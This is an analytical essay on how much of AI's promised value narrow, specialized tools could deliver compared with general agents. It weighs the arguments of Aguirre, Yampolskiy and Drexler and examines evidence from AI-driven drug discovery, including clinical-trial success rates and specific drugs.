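# How Much of AI's Promised Value Narrow Tools Could Deliver

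## What counts as a narrow tool, and what counts as value

A specialized or "narrow" artificial intelligence (AI) system does one kind of work, such as predicting the shapes of proteins or forecasting floods. A general-purpose system such as ChatGPT can draft a contract, fix a computer program and explain a blood test, although nobody trained it specifically for those jobs. The largest AI companies are now building general-purpose systems that also act for long stretches with little supervision. People who study catastrophic risk worry most about these systems, because humans may not be able to control a machine that is capable, versatile and independent.

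In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that people could have almost everything they want from AI without building the most dangerous kind. Whether he is right depends a good deal on which systems his policy would still allow and what unit we use to measure the benefits, both of which are easy to leave vague.

### Autonomy, generality and capability

Aguirre sorts AI systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is how independently a system acts. Generality is how many kinds of task it can take on and how well it adapts to new ones. Intelligence, which others call capability, is how competent it is at cognitive tasks.

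The properties can be drawn as overlapping circles. An auction-bidding bot lies in the autonomy circle alone, since it acts by itself but does one simple thing. A small language model lies in the generality circle alone, since it can respond on any subject but handles most of them rather badly. AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that beats every human at the board game Go, is highly capable but has little generality or autonomy. A driverless car is capable and autonomous, but it only drives. An oracle that answers any question brilliantly but never acts is capable and general. Aguirre puts artificial general intelligence, or AGI, in the middle, where all the circles overlap. The edges are blurry, and Aguirre concedes that pushing hard on one property tends to raise the others. For example, a very general and very capable system may be hard to keep passive.

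A narrow tool is an AI system for one domain or task. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, describe how developers usually make one. The developers start from a task, collect examples of it with the right answers, and adjust the system until it reproduces those answers, hoping that it will do as well on new cases. For a different task they normally start again. The result can still surprise people, but only inside its domain, as when a chess program finds a move that no person would predict.

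A general-purpose model can do many unrelated tasks on request. Its developers begin with no particular task in mind. For a language model, they hide words in a huge body of text and train the model to fill the gaps. To do that well, the model has to form an internal representation of the text, which turns out to be useful for many other tasks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that generality describes the range of tasks a model can do, regardless of how well it performs compared with its contemporaries.

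*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) defines a system as narrow if humans have to adapt it whenever the context changes. It rejects the argument that a language model is narrow because it "only does language", on the grounds that this makes the idea of a single domain meaningless. By the paper's definition, most of today's large general-purpose models are narrow. The definition is coherent but doesn't help a policymaker much, because a law that allowed only "narrow" AI in this sense would allow ChatGPT.

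A general agent is a general-purpose model that plans and carries out long tasks with little human direction. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of "agent", even among the leading companies. OpenAI stresses that the system completes tasks for the user independently, while Anthropic stresses that the model itself decides how to go about them. The same model can also be an agent in one product and not in another. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, distinguish the model (GPT-5, for instance) from the system people use (ChatGPT, which adds web access and other software). A model that previously only answered questions can act once it is given software that lets it plan and operate a computer.

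AGI means a system that is highly autonomous, general and capable all at once, but definitions differ on how high the threshold is. Aguirre sets it for "full" AGI at the level of top human experts in essentially every cognitive task, which no individual human could reach. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets it at roughly the median human. Most of the work that engineers, lawyers and accountants do falls between those two levels, so a ban on AGI would give up far more of AI's value under the lower threshold.

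### Where to draw the line

People who favor "tools" over general agents can have different rules in mind. A narrow-only boundary allows only narrow tools. A no-agents boundary also allows general-purpose models, provided they answer and advise but do not act on their own. A no-AGI boundary allows everything except AGI, including general agents of moderate ability. Aguirre's proposal is much closer to a no-AGI boundary than to a narrow-only one, since it keeps general-purpose models as long as humans can control them. It is therefore a misreading to cite it in support of allowing only narrow tools.

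*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades four systems on scales from 0 to 5. The systems are old, but they show well enough where the boundaries fall. The grades below come from that paper, and the verdicts follow from the definitions above.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Narrow-only | No-agents | No-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
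| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 2 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 3 | barred | allowed | allowed |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | barred | barred | allowed |

The car is the most autonomous of the four, but every boundary permits it because the boundaries restrict autonomy only in systems that are also general. A narrow-only rule therefore doesn't ban machines that act alone. Narrow systems can still be dangerous, and Aguirre would put an expert virology system under stricter oversight even if it were narrow and passive. The chatbot is general, but a person has to read its answer and act on it, so a no-agents boundary would let hundreds of millions of people keep a product they already use, while a narrow-only boundary would not.

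Aguirre lists AlphaFold, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, as narrow. Bengio and colleagues class its later version, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt such models to many tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact or where small molecules bind to them. European regulators lean towards Aguirre's view. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, applied this test to ESM3, a model that designs proteins, predicts their structures and labels their functions. Training its smallest version took about ten times the threshold, but ESM3 works in protein sequences rather than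 human language, so it appears to escape the rules. They suspect that AlphaFold does too.

The disagreement is about how different two tasks must be to count as separate. If doing varied tasks within one science makes a model general, a narrow-only boundary excludes some of the best tools. It seems more sensible to count both AlphaFold and ESM3 as narrow, since neither is useful outside biology.

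A research assistant that runs on a language model is harder to classify. One example is Google's Co-Scientist, which proposes hypotheses for scientists to test. Suppose such an assistant calls AlphaFold to check its ideas. A narrow-only boundary excludes it, even if AlphaFold's contribution is decisive, while a no-AGI boundary allows it. Under a no-agents boundary, the answer depends on how the developer has set it up. Lassiter and Bent relay an argument by Feng and colleagues that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. The same assistant could wait for a scientist's approval before every step, or work alone for days and report at the end. A regulator would then have to police a setting, which is much harder than policing a model. Credit is also hard to assign. If the assistant finds a drug, supporters of narrow tools will reasonably credit AlphaFold, and supporters of general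 AI will reasonably credit the language model.

When a hospital takes a general-purpose model and trains it further on X-rays until it does nothing else, Wang and colleagues still call the result general-purpose. A boundary that allows only narrow tools has to classify it the same way, because somebody must build the general model before the hospital can specialize it.

### Kinds of value

Company revenue is what customers pay the firms that sell AI. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a year. Consumer surplus is the most that users would have paid for something minus what they did pay. Health benefits are measured in deaths prevented or years of healthy life gained. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns that measures like these are not interchangeable, and the gaps between them can be very large.

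Consumer surplus and revenue from generative AI already differ widely. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), estimated that Americans got about $97 billion of surplus from generative AI in 2024. Four of the main sellers took in about $7 billion from it in the United States that year. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2026) used online experiments to measure how much money American adults would want in return for giving up AI chatbots for a month. The mean in March 2026 was $124.50, which comes to about $172 billion a year for 115 million users.

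The median answer, however, was only $11.40, so a minority who value chatbots very highly must account for most of that sum. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* raises a concern about all methods of this kind, which is that people's preferences can adapt or be manipulated. Someone who has come to rely on a chatbot will ask a high price to give it up, whether or not it does them any good.

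GDP can miss a benefit entirely. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) used a representative survey of Korean workers and found almost no correlation between the time workers saved with generative AI and any increase in their output. Workers mostly spent the saved time on leisure at work, which presumably makes them happier but doesn't raise GDP.

The gap can be even wider in medicine. A $200 pill that saves 10,000 retired people a year from a fatal disease would bring in $2 million in annual sales. If each patient values the extra years of life at $500,000, the benefit to them is $5 billion, or 2,500 times as much. GDP might even fall, because the patients no longer need expensive hospital care. So someone who judges AI by economic growth and someone who judges it by lives saved could disagree completely about whether the pill mattered.

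### The narrow share

The narrow share is the value that people could reach under a given boundary by a given date, divided by the value they could reach by that date with no boundary. Both values leave out catastrophe, because the risk of catastrophe is the reason for having a boundary and should be weighed against the value lost to it.

Here is an invented example. The figures are running totals up to each date, and the percentages are the narrow shares.

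| | Deaths prevented by 2035 | Company revenue by 2035 | Deaths prevented by 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No boundary | 1,000,000 | $2.0 trillion | 6,000,000 |
| No-AGI | 950,000 (95%) | $1.8 trillion (90%) | 4,800,000 (80%) |
| No-agents | 800,000 (80%) | $1.2 trillion (60%) | 3,900,000 (65%) |
| Narrow-only | 700,000 (70%) | $0.4 trillion (20%) | 3,000,000 (50%) |

In this imaginary world, a campaigner could truthfully say that narrow tools deliver 70% of the benefits of AI, while an AI company could also truthfully say 20%. With the other boundaries and the later date, the same facts can give any share from 20% to 95%.

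The narrow-only share of deaths prevented falls from 70% to 50% even as the number of people saved more than quadruples, so a falling share doesn't necessarily mean that anyone is worse off. If narrow tools lead to the same cures as general agents but some years later, the share climbs toward 100% over time, even though people died during the delay.

### Kinds of evidence

No one has measured the share of AI's promised value that narrow tools could deliver. It is hard to see how anyone could, because that would mean comparing two futures, at least one of which will never happen. Researchers instead have indirect evidence of quite different kinds.

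The best evidence that a tool has a real benefit is a trial comparing people or places that use it with others that do not. Narrow tools are easier to test this way. Wang and colleagues explain that a task-specific system has an obvious target and a limited range of inputs, and that separate evaluators can repeat the test and compare results. Evaluators of general-purpose models rely heavily on sets of exam-like questions, which are often only loosely connected to real work. This slightly biases the comparison towards narrow tools, which may look better proven only because they are easier to test. Trials also cannot measure the benefits of tools that have not been built.

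A modelled potential is an estimate of what would happen under assumed conditions, such as how much fuel airlines would save if they all used the best route-planning software. It is an upper limit, and usually a generous one, because modellers tend to assume that everyone adopts the technology and nothing else reduces the benefit.

Revenue has the advantage of recording actual payments, which show what buyers want now. But it leaves out free use and does not show what buyers would have bought instead. A bank that pays for a general-purpose model to read invoices might have done nearly as well with a narrow invoice reader. If so, its payment is weak evidence of how much generality is worth.

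Researchers produce task-exposure scores by rating which tasks in each occupation AI could speed up. The scores estimate how much of the economy AI might affect, but they cannot measure how much anyone would gain. The Korean survey is a good reason not to treat saved hours as extra output.

That leaves expert judgment, which can cover the distant future and whole economies but is the hardest to check. Aguirre's claim that tools would be enough is largely expert judgment, and so are most of the confident replies that they would not be.

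## The claim that narrow tools would give most of the benefits

Aguirre writes in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, that if people built AI tools but stopped short of AGI, "we may lose surprisingly little." He says we don't need an AI nuclear physicist to do better nuclear physics, because we already have nuclear physicists and can give them better tools. He thinks the same of biologists and chemists. He admits that curing all diseases would take longer this way, and calls that "a real cost".

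The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes further. In an interview on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he said that narrow systems would give us "all the economic and knowledge benefits". His model is protein folding, where developers train an advanced system for that job alone and a human then uses it to cure diseases. But "all" can't be right even on his own account. Later in the interview he says that human-level agents could automate every cognitive job and eventually all physical labor. What he calls "free labor" would surely be a very large economic benefit, and he doesn't expect us to get it and keep control as well.

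Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. People value AI for the services it provides, such as driving a car or proving a theorem. No service needs every skill, so no single system needs them all. People do need a way to add new services, but developing AI is itself a service that AI can increasingly provide. Drexler calls the eventual collection Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) and argues that AGI agents would add no compelling value to it.

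The nonprofit Foresight Institute makes the most cautious version of the claim. Its Tool AI pathway is a scenario in which powerful systems with limited agency assist people rather than act on their own. Foresight claims only that "many" of the benefits people associate with AGI could arrive this way by 2035, and it offers the scenario for criticism rather than as a prediction.

### What each of them would still allow

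Yampolskiy comes closest to proposing that AI be limited to narrow tools. He would stop developers from training models on "all the data", which is roughly how they make today's language models, and he wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence (AI that is far better than humans at almost everything).

Aguirre's proposal is closer to a no-AGI boundary, but it would still keep general systems of roughly human ability. In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *AI: Autonomous or controllable?* (2025), he described narrow systems guided by general ones that are neither superintelligent nor very autonomous. He still argued for purpose-built tools under human control in the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* (May 2026). Foresight's scenario limits agency rather than generality, so a no-agents boundary fits it best.

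Drexler's position is the hardest to classify. He allows agents as long as their jobs are bounded, and he says that the "C" in CAIS is effectively the "G" in AGI. Each component might pass as a narrow tool, but the collection could do anything, with one service coordinating the others behind a seamless interface. A regulator who inspected only the components would approve the system, but might conclude that it was AGI after inspecting the collection. Drexler concedes that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents.

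This affects what counts as evidence. If a chatbot helps a biologist design a better experiment, Aguirre and Foresight can fairly claim it as a success for tools, while for Yampolskiy it is a benefit that his policy might give up.

### The argument as four premises

None of these writers sets out the argument step by step, so the version below reconstructs what would have to be true for a narrow-only boundary to be worth adopting.

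1. Specification: most benefits come from tasks that people can state in advance with a measurable goal.
2. Supply: developers can build a narrow tool for each such task at acceptable cost.
3. Human completion: people can do the remaining steps without holding up the result for long.
4. Delay: what people lose, or get later, costs less than the risk they avoid.
5. Therefore, a narrow-only boundary would keep most of AI's benefits at a price worth paying.

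Premises 1 to 3 determine the narrow share, and each can be mostly true while the conclusion is false, because their shortfalls compound. Suppose that 80% of the benefits come from tasks people can specify, that developers can build tools for 80% of those, and that people can finish the job in 80% of those cases. The narrow share is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. At 70% each, it is 34%. These figures may be slightly low, since a job that people can't finish quickly may still be worth something.

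Aguirre told Clearer Thinking that training a narrow system is basically a solved problem when developers can find the right measure of success. But he acknowledged that driving turned out to be less narrow than it looked, because good driving is hard to score. A car should stay in its lane, for example, unless a van is blocking the lane and the road ahead is clear. Plenty of office work is even harder to score. A manager who wants a sensible plan for next year probably can't say beforehand how to grade one.

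Drexler replies that a system can focus on a task without a formal specification of it. Developers can let it learn by watching people work, or train a second system to predict whether people would approve of the result. Translation software, for example, works even though nobody has a formula for a good translation. This reply seems right, but Drexler also argues that broad knowledge of the world improves translation. The more a tool relies on such knowledge, the harder it is to build without first building something general.

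Some skills may come only as part of a more general ability. Aguirre gives the example that it would be hard to make a program that writes good poems but can't write an essay. Even where a narrow tool is possible, it may not be worth building. If automating each of 1,000 small tasks is worth $20 million, but a specialized tool for each costs $30 million, nobody will build the tools. A general-purpose model that costs $5 billion and handles all 1,000 tasks would produce $20 billion of value, for a net gain of $15 billion.

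Drexler's answer is to automate the development of AI, so that each new tool costs very little. This could well work, but a system that can build any tool on request is itself extremely general, and Drexler grants that people could use it to build dangerous AGI agents. A strict rule allowing only narrow tools would therefore have to ban the system that made them affordable.

The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes how radiologists fared with CheXpert, an AI system for reading chest X-rays. When a radiologist disagreed with the software, she could accept its statistical best guess or keep her own judgment. She couldn't discuss the case with it, as she might with a colleague, and reach a diagnosis that neither had considered. The article suggests building tools that collaborate, but a tool that can discuss a difficult case starts to resemble a general-purpose model.

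Speed is the other worry. Aguirre told Clearer Thinking that a system which has to keep coming back for human feedback runs at human speed, whereas an autonomous one could run 50 times faster, with 50 copies in parallel. He meant this as a warning about control, but it also means that keeping humans in control would sacrifice much of that speed. The loss would matter most if AI's value lies in replacing whole workflows. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, hopes for a "virtual biologist" that does the research itself, and the researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect most of AI's economic value to come from automating ordinary work across the economy.

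Drexler distinguishes between taking part in a process, guiding it and monitoring it. People can set the goals and check the results without performing every step, and he thinks that in engineering design their oversight improves the product. His reply works best where people can check a result much faster than they could produce it. Some steps are also slow for everyone, which strengthens the case for narrow tools. An autonomous agent would have to wait for a two-year clinical trial just as a human scientist does.

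If AGI is delayed, some people will die waiting for cures it might have found sooner. Aguirre argues that humanity can build AGI later, once it is safe, and almost everyone will still benefit. This assumes that AGI can eventually be made safe. Yampolskiy thinks that controlling superintelligence is as impossible as perpetual motion. Under the permanent ban he proposes, people would never get the benefits that narrow tools can't provide.

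Most supporters of tools seem to agree with Aguirre on this. Nearly every expert Foresight's writers interviewed preferred a Tool AI future "at least for the near term", and a member of the project explained in the comments under Foresight's announcement that people saw it mostly as an interim solution. Another commenter, who had surveyed users of the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that only one of 39 favored banning AI agents. That sample is tiny and unusual, but it suggests that liking tools is quite different from wanting to ban agents.

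### Do specialists beat generalists?

The supply premise would be much safer if specialized systems worked better than general ones. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that they do.

They begin with the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which is roughly that no algorithm is best at every problem. An algorithm does well on one problem by making assumptions that fit it, and those assumptions will be wrong for some other problem. They add that a developer with a fixed amount of energy can concentrate it on a few tasks or spread it thinly over many. Training on several tasks can also cause negative transfer, where a change that improves the model at one task makes it worse at another. Their main example is AlphaFold, and their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't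 be the one that folds our laundry.

The theorem supports less than it appears to. It covers all possible problems, nearly all of which are meaningless jumbles that nobody would want to solve. The problems people care about have a lot in common. Medicine, law and engineering all involve language, cause and effect, and arithmetic, so practice at one may help with another. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure.

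The argument about resources holds only if the specialized tool and the general-purpose model have equal budgets. In the invented example above, the general-purpose model cost $5 billion and each specialized tool cost $30 million. With more than 160 times the money, the general-purpose model could use most of its capacity for unrelated tasks and still outperform a specialized tool at the task that tool was built for.

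Goldfeder and colleagues also point out that some large models send each query to a specialized subset of their internal parameters. They take this as further evidence for specialization, which is fair as a point about engineering. But a narrow-only boundary would still ban such a model, so its success doesn't support the case for narrow tools.

The paper doesn't defend narrow tools as a policy. It states explicitly that generality isn't bad, and it proposes building an AI that can learn to outperform humans at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks they can't. The paper's measure of such an AI is how fast it picks up new skills. A narrow-only boundary would exclude that system, and a no-AGI boundary might too if the system were autonomous.

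*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more concrete design. Developers would train small language models, each an expert in one field, on exercises generated from structured knowledge. For medicine, the source might be a knowledge graph, a map of facts and the relations between them. Questions that require several steps through the graph would train the model to reason as well as to recall. Another small model would split up the user's request and pass the parts to the experts. To evaluate a new drug, for example, it might send questions to a biochemistry model and a legal model, which would then reconcile their findings.

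Only the relevant experts run for any given question, so the authors expect the system to use far less energy than a giant model, perhaps little enough to run on a phone. The plan is appealing but still mostly a proposal. Their conclusion that nobody needs a single giant model depends on such a society of experts being able to outperform the giant models in every field. They also describe the model that directs the experts as general-purpose, so this design too falls outside a narrow-only boundary.

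### The mathematics of 2026

In 2026, general-purpose models solved major open problems in mathematics that no human specialist or specialized program had been able to solve. They did this in a field that ought to suit specialized systems well, because the goal is clear and a computer can check a formal proof line by line. Belova and colleagues cite one such system, AlphaGeometry, which combines a learned model with a deduction engine built only for geometry and has succeeded on problems of the kind set at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

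So specialized systems don't always do best, even in mathematics, which fits the specification premise almost perfectly. A mathematics-only system with the same budget might have done just as well. But nobody appears to have paid for one on that scale, and the supply premise is about what developers can build at acceptable cost.

It is less clear how far the lesson extends. Belova and colleagues had already granted that large language models reason deeply in mathematics and coding, which they attribute to the rigorous, ready-made concepts of those fields. They expect the models to struggle where such concepts are missing. A proof checker can't verify that a drug will work, so success in mathematics is only modest evidence that the models will succeed in biology. Aguirre also thinks it would be really hard to get AlphaFold's abilities out of a language model.

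The results also weaken some proponents' case much more than others'. A model that receives a problem and returns a proof answers rather than acts, so a ban on agents could allow it. Aguirre would want close oversight of such a general and capable model, but his position wouldn't require giving up the theorems it proves, while Yampolskiy's might.

### Examples instead of an estimate

The proponents' evidence is mostly examples, and often the same one. Yampolskiy, Aguirre, and Goldfeder and colleagues all cite protein folding. AlphaFold is a real achievement, but protein folding was unusually well suited to a narrow tool. Biologists had spent decades building a public archive of known structures that AlphaFold could learn from, and they agreed on how to score a prediction. A list of narrow AI's successes will naturally be full of problems like that, so we can't use it to estimate how many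 of the other problems we care about are similar.

Drexler's argument has a different weakness. He defines CAIS as comprehensive, so in his view anyone who says an AGI could do more has either misunderstood the model or rejected it as infeasible or incoherent. By definition, CAIS could therefore deliver 100% of the benefits. But the definition doesn't answer the questions that matter, which are whether anyone can build CAIS and whether it would be any safer than AGI.

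Foresight consulted more widely, but Aguirre is one of the 13 contributors it lists for the Tool AI pathway, so their support isn't fully independent of his. Foresight also published questions with the forecasting site Metaculus about milestones in the scenario. The answers will eventually show whether particular tools arrived on time, but not what general agents would have achieved by the same date.

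To estimate the share of AI's benefits that narrow tools could deliver, someone would have to list the hoped-for benefits before looking at which ones narrow tools can provide, decide how much each is worth, and then work out what each would require. None of these writers attempts this. Their examples show that the share is well above zero, but it could still be 30% or 90%.

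## Drug discovery and biomedical research

New medicines are probably the benefit people most often hope AI will bring. They also provide unusually good evidence about AI's value, because companies have to test a drug on people before they can sell it, so a drug that passes its trials has already helped some patients. Accurate predictions of protein shapes don't by themselves show that any patient has benefited.

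### From a disease to an approved drug

A company usually begins by choosing a target, a molecule in the body, most often a protein, that seems to drive the disease. Its chemists then look for a drug that acts on the target without poisoning the patient, and test it in cells and animals. Human trials follow in three phases, which AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* describes using guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In Phase 1, doctors give the drug to 20 to 100 people to find a safe dose. In Phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients and look for signs that it works. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients and takes one to four years. The FDA then decides whether to approve the drug.

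Narrow tools have clearly improved the design of molecules. Santoro (2026) writes in the magazine ProMarket that the company Absci can design a working antibody by testing fewer than 100 candidates, while the older approach was to screen millions of compounds. Insilico Medicine, another company, reports going from a target to a drug ready for its first safety tests in about 18 months, for roughly $2.6 million. The same work used to take four to six years.

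Choosing the target is much harder to automate than designing the molecule. Santoro points out that molecule design is mostly chemistry and physics, where the rules are known and data are plentiful. To choose a target, a scientist has to understand what causes the disease, and for many diseases nobody does. This difference illustrates the specification premise. Software can score whether a molecule binds to a given protein and avoids related ones. Finding the protein to block to stop Alzheimer's is also an easy goal to state, but nobody can check the answer without years of trials.

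The supply premise is also better supported here than in mathematics, because investors will evidently fund narrow tools when the product is valuable enough. *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* (Dogum, 2026) reports that Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind, raised $5 billion in November 2026.

### How AI-discovered drugs do in trials

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) was the first analysis of whether such drugs succeed more often than others. It found that 80–90% of the drugs that companies founded around AI had taken into trials succeeded in Phase 1, far above the historical average. About 40% succeeded in Phase 2, in line with the historical average for that phase.

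*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* notes that Phase 1 mainly tests whether a molecule is safe and how the body absorbs and clears it, while Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps the patient. The results are what we would expect if AI designs better molecules but doesn't yet choose better targets.

The samples are very small, however. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports 21 successes out of 24 in Phase 1 and 4 out of 10 in Phase 2. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true Phase 2 success rate runs from about 12% to 74%. That range is consistent with AI having greatly raised or greatly lowered the rate.

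The Phase 1 result is firmer, but its strength depends on the benchmark. Santoro puts the normal Phase 1 success rate at about half, while according to FDA guidance about 70% of drugs move on. The interval for 21 out of 24 runs from about 68% to 97%, which excludes Santoro's figure but not the FDA's. The sample also included existing drugs that AI had matched to new diseases. Some of these had presumably been through safety tests already, so they were likely to pass Phase 1 whatever AI contributed. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* also notes that companies use the label "AI-discovered" inconsistently and that many of the results came from the companies themselves.

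A newer analysis by the health-data company IQVIA addresses some of these problems. Roland (2026) explains in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that it included only programs whose use of AI the analysts had verified, and compared them with programs at other small companies. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI programs succeeded in Phase 1, a substantial advantage over the others. In Phase 2, the two groups had similar success rates. The Phase 2 result is mildly encouraging, because if AI were only getting weak drugs through the safety tests, more of them should have failed at that stage.

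The IQVIA sample is also small, and companies were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the AI companies may simply have been better at running trials. Industry-wide success rates didn't change from the previous year, and development took as long as it had at any time in the past decade.

The ordinary Phase 2 results mostly reflect targets that humans chose. The largest group of programs in IQVIA's sample used AI to design a molecule, typically for a target that biologists already knew about, and fewer used it to find the target. How well AI chooses targets is therefore still largely untested.

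### What a higher success rate is worth

An example shows why it matters so much which phase improves. Suppose that 50% of drugs succeed in Phase 1, 40% in Phase 2 and 60% in Phase 3, and that regulators approve 90% of those that pass all three. The trials cost $4 million, $13 million and $20 million per drug, respectively. Santoro reports these costs and the first two success rates, although he adds that Phase 3 often costs far more. The Phase 3 success rate and the approval rate are assumptions.

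To get one approval, a company needs 1 ÷ (0.6 × 0.9), or about 1.9, drugs entering Phase 3. That requires 4.6 drugs entering Phase 2, which in turn requires 9.3 entering Phase 1. Multiplying the number of drugs in each phase by the cost of a trial in that phase, then adding the results, gives the total trial cost per approval.

| | Drugs entering Phase 1 | Entering Phase 2 | Entering Phase 3 | Trial spending per approved drug |
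|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 9.3 | 4.6 | 1.9 | $134 million |
| Phase 1 success rises to 85% | 5.4 | 4.6 | 1.9 | $119 million |
| Phase 2 success rises to 70% | 5.3 | 2.6 | 1.9 | $93 million |

AI's best-documented improvement is in Phase 1, where multiplying the success rate by roughly 1.7 saves $15 million per approved drug. A similar improvement in Phase 2 saves almost $42 million, because a drug that fails in Phase 2 has wasted $17 million, compared with $4 million for one that fails in Phase 1.

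The difference nearly disappears if we count drugs rather than dollars. Out of 100 candidates entering Phase 1, about 11 reach the market at baseline, 18 with the better Phase 1 and 19 with the better Phase 2. This is why the Boston Consulting Group could estimate, in an analysis that Santoro cites, that AI roughly doubles a drug's chance of reaching the market, even though the saving in trial costs is modest. Which measure is more relevant depends on what is scarce, which is probably the money and patients for trials now that AI has made candidates cheap to design.

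The example leaves out large costs, including the extra trials that companies often run within a phase, laboratory work, and years of waiting. Santoro puts the full cost of bringing a drug to market at about $2.6 billion, so the totals in the table are useful for comparing improvements but much too low as estimates of a drug's full cost.

### Rentosertib and zasocitinib

Rentosertib, Insilico's drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is the best evidence that specialized AI can help choose a target as well as design a molecule. Insilico used AI for both. The drug blocks a protein called TNIK, which nobody had previously linked to fibrosis, according to one of the lead investigators of the drug's trial. Insilico's software works only on biology and chemistry, so it counts as narrow here.

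*Redefining drug discovery* describes the Phase 2a trial, which enrolled 71 patients at 21 sites in China and lasted 12 weeks. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the main lung result was that the volume of air patients could breathe out rose by 98.4 mL on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 mL on the placebo. That is encouraging for a disease in which lung function normally declines. But the three dosing groups and the placebo group each had fewer than 20 patients, and 12 weeks is too short to learn whether patients live longer.

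The first patient in Phase 3 received the drug in September 2026. The trial will give about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centers either the drug or a placebo for a year, and the main results should arrive around October 2029. So AI may have saved several years at the start of the project, but the last trial will still take about three years.

Zasocitinib is closer to reaching patients. It is a pill for psoriasis, which causes scaly patches on the skin, and it blocks a protein called TYK2. Nimbus discovered it and Takeda now owns it. In two Phase 3 trials, 69–71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on a placebo. Takeda also tested it against deucravacitinib, an approved pill with the same target. Stein Gold (2026), in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, reports that 36.5% of patients had completely clear skin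 on zasocitinib, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib. Stein Gold, who led the trial, credits the difference partly to how selectively zasocitinib blocks TYK2. The FDA should decide whether to approve the drug in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

Not everyone agrees that AI discovered Nimbus's TYK2 inhibitor. Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds using machine learning and physics-based simulations. *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor*, by Schrödinger, the software company that worked with Nimbus, emphasizes the simulations. It also mentions that the team switched to targeting a different part of the protein after other scientists published promising data. A Takeda vice president gave AI much more credit in an interview with Dermatology Times, but Nimbus's head of research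 told the trade publication PharmaVoice that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

The dispute affects how much of the benefit we should credit to AI. It matters less for the choice between narrow and general systems, because both the simulations and the machine learning were specialized, and Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, before today's chatbots existed. Zasocitinib shows how much patients can gain from a better molecule for a target that biologists already understand, but it provides no evidence about whether narrow tools can find new targets.

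As of mid-November 2026, AIAIAI.FYI listed no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval, and many have failed. Recursion dropped REC-994, its leading drug, in 2025 after early signs of a benefit didn't last. *AI in Drug Discovery* adds that BenevolentAI cut 30% of its staff after its leading drug failed. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that a drug Verge Genomics found with AI for the nerve disease ALS never got beyond an early trial. DSP-1181's developers stopped work on it even though it looked safe in Phase 1. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that companies often make such decisions for reasons unrelated to the molecule, including competition and business strategy. Most conventional drugs fail too, so a list of failures measures AI no better than a list of successes would.

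### The case for a virtual biologist

Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, argues that people who think of AI as a tool for analyzing data miss most of what it could do for medicine. He envisions a "virtual biologist" that does everything human biologists do, including choosing questions, designing experiments, running them through lab robots or by instructing people, and inventing new methods. Millions of copies could work at once. Such a system would be autonomous, general and extremely capable, so even a no-AGI boundary would exclude it.

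Amodei starts from the claim that a few discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. His examples include CRISPR gene editing, mRNA vaccines and cheap genome sequencing. A small number of scientists make these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests that talent matters more than luck or long experiments. Many of the discoveries could have come years sooner, and most don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them in parallel. He therefore guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

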